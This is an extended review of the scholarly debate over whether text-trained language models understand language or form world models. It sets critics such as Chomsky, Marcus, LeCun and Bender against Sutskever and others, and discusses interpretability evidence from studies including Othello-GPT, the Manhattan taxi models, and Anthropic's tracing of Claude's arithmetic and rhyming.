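The linguist Noam Chomsky based his objection on a theory of how children learn to speak. He holds that humans are born with a universal grammar, which rules out most conceivable languages and lets a child learn a real one from little data. Language models have no such restriction. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times opinion piece by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, says that these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily.

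Chomsky and his co-authors illustrated their broader argument with a falling apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity, so it covers what could and could not happen. They thought that machine learning stops at description and prediction. Such programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible, they argued, so their predictions will "always be superficial and dubious". They expected ChatGPT to misread sentences whose grammar differs from that of similar-looking ones, and to swing between saying anything and taking no position. They called these defects "ineradicable", though they allowed that the programs could help with computer programming and with rhymes for light verse.

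The piece criticizes language models as science and also predicts how well they will perform. Chomsky had made the scientific criticism on its own in May 2022, in a comment that Marcus printed in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. He compared GPT-3 to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". A theory of human language should explain why people speak the languages they do and not others, and a system that can learn any language doesn't explain this. But a program that is useless as a theory of the mind can still give correct answers, as a pocket calculator does.

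Chomsky and colleagues noted that machine learning systems can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. So can people, depending on what they are taught. The forecast needs a further argument about what a model will do after training, when it may give the two statements very different probabilities. The forecast also assumes that a system cannot learn to produce explanations by predicting text that contains them, which experiments can test.

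### Lossy compression

Ted Chiang, a science-fiction author and technical writer, compared ChatGPT to lossy compression, which discards details and fills them in with an approximation, mainly to explain false statements. His New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) opens with a fault in a Xerox photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored only one image for patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one. The copied numbers were sharp and easy to read, so a reader could not tell that two of them were wrong.

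Chiang asked readers to imagine saving the whole web on a server with one per cent of the space required. A program could do this by storing statistical regularities instead of the text, and would then answer questions with the gist. He thought language models work much like this. They fill gaps with something that fits the surrounding material, and their fluent prose hides what was lost. He therefore expected them to produce fabrications, and thought the only way to catch these was to compare the answer with the original.

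Chiang took seriously the idea that extreme compression could require understanding, since the shortest way to store a million sums is to write a calculator program. He doubted that language models had reached such understanding, because GPT-3 failed at sums with large numbers. He was also less definite than Chomsky about the future. He did not know whether developers could stop models from fabricating while still letting them reword text harmlessly, and he said the analogy would no longer apply once models produced text good enough to train new models on.

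The one per cent figure describes the imagined server and is not a measurement of ChatGPT. The comparison also fits a model that answers from memory much better than one that can search, because a model with a search tool can read the original page and copy the floor areas from it.

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published a list of predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He assumed from rumours that GPT-4 would have essentially the same design as GPT-3. The table summarises each prediction and the kind of system it covers.

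| | Prediction | System covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 will still make a significant number of stupid errors, and it will be hard to know beforehand when. | GPT-4 |
| 2 | Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable. It will solve many old test items but fail in longer, more complex scenarios, and will not be trustworthy enough for medical advice. | GPT-4 |
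| 3 | Fluent fabrications will be common and easy to induce, and will add to the risk of misinformation. Safeguards will be too weak in some cases and too strict in others. | GPT-4 and its safeguards |
| 4 | Developers will not be able to connect its output to databases, virtual assistants or other programs with dependable results. | Products that contain GPT-4 |
| 5 | "By itself" it will not be AGI. "Without external aids" it will not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile robot. | GPT-4 alone |
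| 6 | Aligning what machines do with what people want will remain an unsolved problem. | GPT-4 and AI generally |
| 7 | Language models will be at most part of the route to AGI. Within a decade, the focus will move from pure scaling to combining them with other techniques. | Future AI systems |

The right-hand column matters because one success can count for one prediction and against another. Suppose a language model writes a database query, other software runs it, and the model uses the result correctly, thousands of times in a row. That would be evidence against the fourth prediction, that such connections will not be dependable. It would not be evidence against the fifth, which covers only models working without outside help, and it would fit the seventh, that language models will be combined with other tools.

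The other critics attached conditions too. Browning and LeCun wrote about systems trained "on language alone", which leaves out models that also learn from images or from the results of their actions. Marcus's reply to Alexander excluded language models combined with symbolic systems. These conditions were in the original texts, not added after a forecast failed. But they make the predictions easy to misuse. When an agent succeeds using tools, people may assume without evidence either that the model could have managed without them or that the tools did the difficult part.

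Most of the predictions on the list also use terms like "common", "reliable" and "a significant number" instead of figures, so two fair-minded people could score the same model differently. Marcus (2025), reviewing his past predictions, judged that the list had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh prediction still pending. He reissued the list almost word for word in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*.

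### Marcus and LeCun in late 2026

Marcus still considers AI too unreliable for many uses, but much of his argument is now about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 13, 2026), he cited studies in which companies got little return on their spending. He acknowledged the argument that reliability is improving, but replied that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. But a company can lose money on a capable system, so poor returns are at best indirect evidence about reasoning.

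Nine days later, Marcus responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". Marcus credits Alpöge's months of guidance and Lean, a symbolic proof-checking system whose library contains more than two million lines of mathematics. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that the method will not transfer easily to fields such as biology or business, where no program can check every step.

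This is consistent with his long-standing support for hybrids, but it is a much narrower claim than the one he and Davis made in 2020, when they wrote that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". Lean can reject a faulty step, but someone or something has to propose the correct one. The combination also differs from the design he called for in 2022, with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core", because Lean is a separate program that the model uses.

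In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reported in July that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end. LeCun has left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to build what he calls world models, which predict what will happen in an environment, including how different actions would change it. In an interview with James Manyika for the journal Daedalus (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he described using such a model to work backwards from a desired result, such as a chemical compound with a certain property, to the actions that would produce it.

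In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, where he considers the sequences predictable. He contrasted this with the physical world, according to *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. He said teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His forecast about language alone has not changed since 2022, but he now counts mathematics as a strength of word prediction instead of a weakness.

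He supports the forecast with a calculation, which the same site reported in *Training AI on Text Alone Will Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second:

Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60 to 90 terabytes

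Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has taken in about as much data by eye as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough. But the calculation compares volume, which is a poor measure of what a learner can use, since much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else, which suggests that the amount of visual data is not what matters. Unlike a model trained only on text, however, they move about, touch things and find out what happens.

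## The argument that predicting text well requires modelling what it describes

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply to these critics on March 15, 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked his interviewer, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, to imagine the last page of a complicated detective novel, where the detective has gathered the clues and the suspects and is about to name the criminal. To predict that name accurately, a reader has to have worked out who did it. Sutskever concluded that the more accurately a network predicts text, the better it understands the text.

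Sutskever argued that to predict text very well, a network has to capture something of whatever produced it, even though it may seem to learn only correlations between words, as Marcus and Davis had said of GPT-3. He described text as a "projection of the world" because what people write depends on their circumstances, thoughts and feelings. He pointed to an early OpenAI network that learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable.

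That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that prediction might take a model beyond human ability. He suggested that a good enough network could extrapolate from how ordinary people behave to how someone with far greater insight would. He cited no experiment to support this.

### A coin under three cups

In a smaller case one can work out exactly what prediction demands. Take this text:

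> The coin is under the left cup. Ana swaps the left and middle cups. Ben swaps the middle and right cups. The coin is now under the …

Word associations might lead a reader to guess "left", the position mentioned right after "coin". But a reader who tracks the coin through the swaps, from left to middle and then to right, predicts "right", the position mentioned least in the text.

Now suppose the training text contains many such stories, and their writers pick each swap at random from the three possible pairs of cups. A single swap leaves the coin equally likely to be under any cup, because one of the three possible swaps keeps it in place and the other two move it to different cups. A program that ignores any one swap can therefore do no better than give each cup a probability of one third, so its average penalty on the last word is at least about 1.1, the negative logarithm of 1/3. A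 program that uses every swap can bring the penalty close to zero.

The network could predict the coin's position by memorising every story. There are only 27 possible stories with two swaps, but 177,147 with ten. The network could instead update the coin's position after each swap. This takes only nine facts, one giving the new position for each combination of cup and swap, and it also works for unfamiliar stories. So if the stories vary enough and the network has limited room, it can reach a low penalty only by tracking the coin. The nine facts are a small model of the situation, and the network can learn them from text alone.

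However, a real network will learn them only if the stories are common enough in the training data to matter, the network can represent the updating rule, and training finds it.

### Researchers who thought it was already happening

In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) called word prediction a universal task because every kind of knowledge helps with it. Grammar rules out most candidate words, for example, and knowing where Abraham Lincoln was born helps complete a sentence about his birthplace. Manning thought models had already picked up broad knowledge of language and the world this way, but he considered that knowledge very incomplete and wanted to add images and other sensory data.

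Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, made the case to a wider public in an October 2023 interview on the television programme 60 Minutes. He accepted that language models predict the next word, but argued that predicting it very accurately requires understanding the sentence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, based his argument on conversations with LaMDA. In one, he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he changed the example to a violin dropped on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he concluded that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He argued that anyone who calls this understanding fake should say how to tell it from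 the real kind.

The bottle is a weaker example than the cups. "Bottle" and "violin" probably occur near "broke" more often than "bowling ball" does, so a program could answer correctly by comparing those frequencies. Agüera y Arcas's story about a pair of glasses is harder to answer this way. Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and Bob hides them under a cushion while she is out. LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer first. But psychologists have long used stories of this form to test children, and the web contains many versions. Agüera y Arcas acknowledged that LaMDA made up a favourite island when asked for one, and he thought that long arguments would need drafting and revision, which it could not do.

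For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 tasks chosen because they were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. They asked it to write code that draws a unicorn, and to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows of three and rest the laptop on them. The researchers judged that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI, although it did badly on tasks that required planning ahead. Outsiders could not check how new the tasks were, because OpenAI kept the training data secret.

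### What a low average error leaves open

The detective novel also shows the argument's weak point. Suppose the book is 100,000 tokens long and has five suspects. A program that guesses among them at random incurs a penalty of about 1.6 on the culprit's name. Solving the murder would lower its average penalty per token by only 0.000016. Learning grammar and the author's style would lower it far more, so the program could predict nearly every word well without connecting any clues. It could also get the name right without solving the murder, since the culprit in such novels is rarely the obvious suspect and a review in the training text may reveal the ending.

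Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue much as Marcus had that the scaling laws are a poor guide to how a model will do on tests of reasoning. But they do not side with the critics, and argue that next-token prediction is a way of acquiring language and sets no fundamental limit on what a model can then do with it.

One remedy is to score only the words that depend on the ability in question. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected story passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. None of the leading language models they tried got more than 1% of these words right. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got 86% right when it was first shown a few worked examples. Sutskever's argument would lead one to expect this kind of improvement, and also that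 larger models would stop making many of the errors Marcus had pointed out, as Scott Alexander observed.

Sutskever did not think good prediction had made models dependable. He told Patel that if language models had little economic value by 2030, which he thought unlikely, the reason would be poor reliability. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, they first discussed models' uneven abilities, or "jaggedness". By then, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he saw 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research.

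### Positions between the camps

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute thought both camps relied too much on intuition. Their 2022 paper, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describes a test in which BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. BERT scored nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

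Mitchell and Krakauer feared that much larger models could find clues like this, too subtle for people to notice, in any test. They thought human understanding relies instead on compact, causal concepts, such as Newton's account of the planets. But they also asked what to call a system that could use correlations to do everything people do with understanding. They tentatively answered that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, suited to problems with vast amounts of recorded data, while people would keep the advantage where data are scarce and causes are clear. Unlike the octopus argument, their view is open to evidence, because researchers can remove the clues from a test or look inside the model.

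In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. He argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong" has really asked which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star" in the same way, though that completion doesn't state a fact about the world. He compares a bare model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but does not believe anything.

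Shanahan considered the possibility that training had produced inner mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replied that, whatever its mechanisms, a bare model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. This is compatible with Sutskever's argument, because a network can model what a text describes without having any way to find out whether the description is true. For example, a network that tracks the coin gets the story right whether or not anyone moved a real cup.

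Reasoning was a harder case for Shanahan, because logic does not depend on the facts. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. He thought larger models might eventually match a theorem prover, but that nobody could fully trust such a model without finding a mechanism inside it that follows the logic. *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* quotes a blog commenter, Nabeel Q, who objected that we know the training process but not the mechanism it produced. Evolution is also a fairly simple process that has produced very complex creatures.

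In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denied having meant that chatbots are "just" predictors and cannot have beliefs, as some readers had thought. He was asking when the word "belief" fits. People use it for creatures that can check something, such as whether a pot is full, and then change what they say. A simple chatbot cannot do this, so the word fits it poorly. The word fits better as developers add cameras, web access, the ability to run code, or a body.

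In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the whole discussion of models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), described language models as less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval. He and Henry Farrell restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, where they compare models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

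The comparison explains how a model can be useful and affect society without having a mind, but it does not settle whether the model can keep track of the coin. A library that holds every cup story cannot work out how a new one ends, but a bureaucracy can if its clerks apply the nine facts.

### What researchers believed in 2022

Julian Michael, who wrote the essay on the octopus, also helped run the survey of language-technology researchers held in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About half of the respondents counted agreed that a text-only model could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey. Those 327 had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous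 three years, and they were about 5% of all the researchers who had done so.

Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and respondents had guessed on average that 49% would. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand from text even though such tests could not measure its understanding.

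Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use, so part of the split may be over what the word means. The sample also over-represented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. Since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, against 31% in Europe, agreement across the whole field may have been below half.

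Only 17% of respondents thought that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, though respondents had expected 47% to think so. Believing that a text model could understand did not imply confidence in scaling.

### Bender and Bubeck in 2025

On March 25, 2025, Bender debated Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI, on whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bubeck said in his opening remarks that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". Bender and colleagues had used almost the same words in 2021 to mean that readers supply the meaning and the program has none. Bubeck meant that people can judge a system's understanding only by talking to it and probing its depth.

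Bender and Bubeck also agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but for different reasons. Bender argued that a system's text responses to text prompts show only how closely it models its training data. Bubeck was impressed that models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no person can solve alone, but he thought only sustained questioning could reveal understanding. He suggested that people ask themselves whether a chatbot had helped *them* to understand something. A textbook can also help a student understand something, so a chatbot doing so would give Bender no reason to change her mind.

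In closing, Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in education, healthcare and the law, where she considers it worse than nothing. Bubeck told people to try the tools and see whether they were any good, and called language models both parrot and spark. Much of this could not settle the question they were debating. Bender's remark about training data comes closest to a testable claim, because it suggests that a system should do worse as problems become less like anything in that data.

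## What models trained on text represent internally

In 2021 Bender and colleagues inferred from what language models are trained on that they have no model of the world. Researchers have since looked inside trained models to check, and have tried versions of three tests that Bender and Koller described in 2020.

### Three tests from 2020

Bender and Koller followed the octopus thought experiment with two narrower ones. In the first, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but gets no compiler and no examples of what any program outputs. It must then run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller called both tests ridiculous and unfair to make the point that the training data lack what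 the model would need.

Bender and Koller were more cautious about translation. In 2018, researchers had built programs that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that, by their argument, it would then follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. Success at translation therefore could not have refuted them. It would only have meant that a program's lack of understanding implies less about how well it performs.

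### Running programs

Language models can often work out what a short program will output. On CRUXEval, a 2024 test with 800 short Python functions, GPT-4 predicted the output correctly 81% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. This result doesn't meet the conditions of the Java test, because GPT-4's training text almost certainly included many programs alongside their results, in manuals, forum posts and unit tests.

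Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs, so they controlled all of its training text. The programs direct Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers, using five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text shows five starting grids, the grids that result from running a program on them, and then the program itself. It never shows the intermediate grids after each command.

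After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids. It learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. Halfway through training, about 10% of its programs were correct. Three-quarters of the way through, its programs had become varied and more like those in the training data, but only 25% were correct.

Jin and Rinard used probes to test whether the model kept track of the robot. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. After each command the model wrote, their probes predicted the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe scored 82%.

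However, the model might have stored only a list of its commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same internal activity. If the activity were only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. Instead, the best probe's score fell from 82% to 76%, and a simpler probe's from 79% to 67%, so the model's activity is tied to what the commands actually do. The small drop for the best probe also shows that 82% would have been weak evidence without this control, because a powerful probe can do much of the computation itself.

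The grids are examples of inputs and outputs, like the unit tests that Bender and Koller had counted as partial grounding, so this experiment is not the Java test either. But Jin and Rinard used a standard transformer that only predicted the next token, so nobody had to build in the ability to interpret such examples, at least for a language with five commands and no loops or conditions. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to run programs from code alone.

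### Matching pictures to words

Image models and language models both turn an input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar inputs get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as models grow, the distances between embeddings of the same inputs become more alike from one model to another, even when one model learns from pictures and the other from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that it happens because both kinds of data come from the same world.

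If so, one could match pictures to words by their distances alone. Suppose that in an image model, three unlabelled groups of photographs, A, B and C, are placed so that A is 0.3 from B and 0.9 from C, and B is 0.7 from C. In a language model, "cat" is 0.3 from "dog" and 0.8 from "airplane", and "dog" is 0.7 from "airplane". If A is "cat", B is "dog" and C is "airplane", the squared differences between the two sets of distances add up to 0.01. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises the total to 0.05, and the other four pairings all give more than 0.3. The first pairing is therefore the best guess, even though neither model was trained on labelled pictures.

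Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, did this with ten classes of object, which can be paired in about 3.6 million ways. Most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. With DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, they matched up to 80% of the classes in one dataset and all ten in another. These tests used labels to average the photographs in each class. When a program sorted the photographs into groups instead, the best combination of models named 51.1% of the photographs correctly. Accuracy fell as they added classes, even though they chose the larger sets to be easy to match.

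The language models' training text was less independent of images than the photograph test requires. Most of the models were sentence encoders, which developers had trained further on pairs of related sentences. For the encoders with the best results, these pairs included captions that different people had written for the same photograph, so the text already contained some visual information.

Two studies from late 2026 go further. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched individual photographs with individual captions, using image and text collections that did not overlap. Its error measure is the share of captions that rank above the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The error averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, compared with less than 0.001 for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images.

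A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that this method fails for most pairs of models. By their standard, it failed in 68 of 105 attempts. They then pooled seven image models into one set of embeddings and three language models into another, and aligned the two pools. None of these attempts failed, and the average error dropped from 0.146 to 0.010. Without pooling, they also got a usable match between DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary text-generating model. But across ten harder datasets, the pooled method named only 19.6% of images correctly on average.

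Next-token prediction may not be the best way to learn this structure from text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a small text model trained to predict embeddings instead of tokens, a method associated with LeCun. Matching this model to an image model without any captioned images gave 86.0% accuracy on ten classes. The same procedure failed with a model trained on the same texts by next-token prediction.

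Other researchers doubt that the representations of image and text models are converging at all. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the original evidence came from small datasets in which each image had exactly one matching text, and that the match with images has mostly stopped improving in newer, stronger language models. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models will not change this because the mismatch comes from the data. These findings are compatible with a coarse match, since representations learned from text and from photographs may both place cats closer to dogs than to airplanes but still differ on finer points.

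None of these alignment methods can count the jumping dogs in a photograph, so the photograph test as Bender and Koller described it remains unmet. But the pattern of distances in text is enough to pick out the cats from ten groups of photographs, once someone supplies the photographs and a matching procedure. Bender and Koller therefore went too far when they wrote that, for a system with no other signal, English sentences contain no information about which things outside language a speaker might mean. Like Michael's octopus before it came ashore, the language model itself still has no link to any cat.

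### Translation without translated texts

The early unsupervised translation programs began by roughly matching words between two languages, using aligned embeddings of their vocabularies. They used these matches to produce poor translations, then trained on turning those translations back into the original sentences. As the translations improved, they became better training material.

By 2019, unsupervised translation systems, which learn without translated sentences, had caught up with the supervised systems of five years earlier for languages similar to English, but not with the supervised systems of their own time. Researchers score translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2018 a team at Facebook reached 28.1 from English to French with an unsupervised system. The next year Mikel Artetxe and colleagues reached 22.5 from English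 to German, half a point above the supervised winner of a 2014 competition. But supervised systems had reached 28.4 on the same test by 2017. For Nepali and Sinhala, which differ more from English and have less text online, unsupervised systems scored close to zero in 2019.

Large language models now translate well, but this doesn't test Bender and Koller's condition, because their training data can include translations. In 2023, Google researchers searched the training data of PaLM, one of the company's models, and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages, which had been included unintentionally.

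A result from 2025 sounds similar but concerns translation between models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues converted one text model's embeddings into those of another, without any text that both models had processed. They trained the converter to produce output that was hard to tell from real embeddings, and to return the original when an embedding was converted there and back. Depending on the models, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the converted one 82% to 100% of the time. With CLIP's embeddings, the rate ranged from almost zero to 72%.

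This creates a privacy risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings can recover part of the original emails or medical records. The finding is limited evidence about meaning, because models that all learned from English could share an arrangement that English itself has, however that arrangement relates to the world.

### Editing a board position inside a model

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. This is called causal intervention, and the best-known example is the Othello-GPT study, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023.

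Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over lines of the opponent's discs. A square can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave the model no rules and no description of the board, but only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. Memorising games could not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games.

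A nonlinear probe read the state of each square on the Othello board (black, white or empty) with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes initially had errors of about 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. This is a more useful way to record the board because the model predicts moves for both players in turn.

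Li and colleagues then edited the internal activity so that the probe read one disc differently, and let the model continue. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position when checked against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average after the edit was 0.06 errors. No sequence of moves in the training data could have led to such a board, so the model must have calculated the legal moves from its representation of the position.

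This refutes the general inference that a network trained only on sequences of symbols cannot contain a model of what the symbols describe. It also bears on Bender and Koller's earlier argument that a network's internal representations are not standing meanings because they lack interpretations, such as a means of testing them for truth. Othello-GPT's representation of a square can be tested for truth, because the square either holds the represented disc or doesn't. However, the researchers supplied that interpretation, and Harnad had asked whether symbols could mean something without someone outside the system to interpret them. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a text about a kettle does not specify most facts about the kettle.

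### Sums and rhymes in Claude

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They approximated its calculations with a network that was easier to interpret, because its units, called features, mostly correspond to recognisable things such as a word or a property of a number. They could then see how the features influenced each other, and test their findings by switching features on or off in the original model.

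To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, so that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The last-digit feature was also active in texts that did not mention addition, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. This explanation matched what people write about addition, not the calculation the model had performed.

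The rhyming example began with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

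Jin and Rinard had already found weak evidence of looking ahead. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two commands in advance with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state would not change. The poems are much stronger evidence, because changing the planned word changed the words before it. A model can therefore produce one token at a time and still choose a token because of a word it plans to use later in the line. But the model planned a word, which is form, and choosing a rhyme does not require communicative intent.

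Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show what can happen inside a language model, but they don't establish how often it happens.

### A taxi model and the map of Manhattan

The most influential counter-evidence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a sequence of its start, destination and every turn. The most accurate model, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

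Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added nonexistent streets only when the real ones could not explain a route. The resulting map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To test whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors to routes from the true map, and concluded that slips alone did not. The model also did much worse when they forced the taxi off its route, as a closed road might. They concluded that the model was far from having recovered the street map, although it looked nearly perfect when judged by its turns.

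Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the model trained on random routes and found that it did contain a map. Probes could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. Editing the activity could move the taxi to another intersection, and the model then continued from there. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this representation, the turns stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

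They attribute the impossible streets to the model losing track of its position. The model stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This happens mostly late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Removing this interference between patterns eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability the model had given to illegal moves, depending on the type of failure.

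Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups are harmless because a turn that is legal at one intersection is also legal at the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something comparable in Othello models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. When they adapted the models to new tasks with a little data, the models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even if the discs were in different places.

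Beckmann and colleagues call the taxi model's map highly faithful, but their evidence is stronger for intersections than for the streets between them. When they activated one intersection and gave the model a turn, the correct next intersection had the strongest response for 76.6% of streets. The editing test was also lenient, since an intersection passed if the edit worked in just one ride. The earlier observations about behaviour still stand. In the forced detours, 25.6% of rides included an illegal move, whether the fault lay in the map or in the model's sense of position. The model can therefore have a map of its world and still be unreliable, which weakens any inference from errors to the absence of a world model, or from the presence of one to reliable performance.

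### Orbits without gravity

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also examined whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets learns why they move. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. A model could predict positions well using either account.

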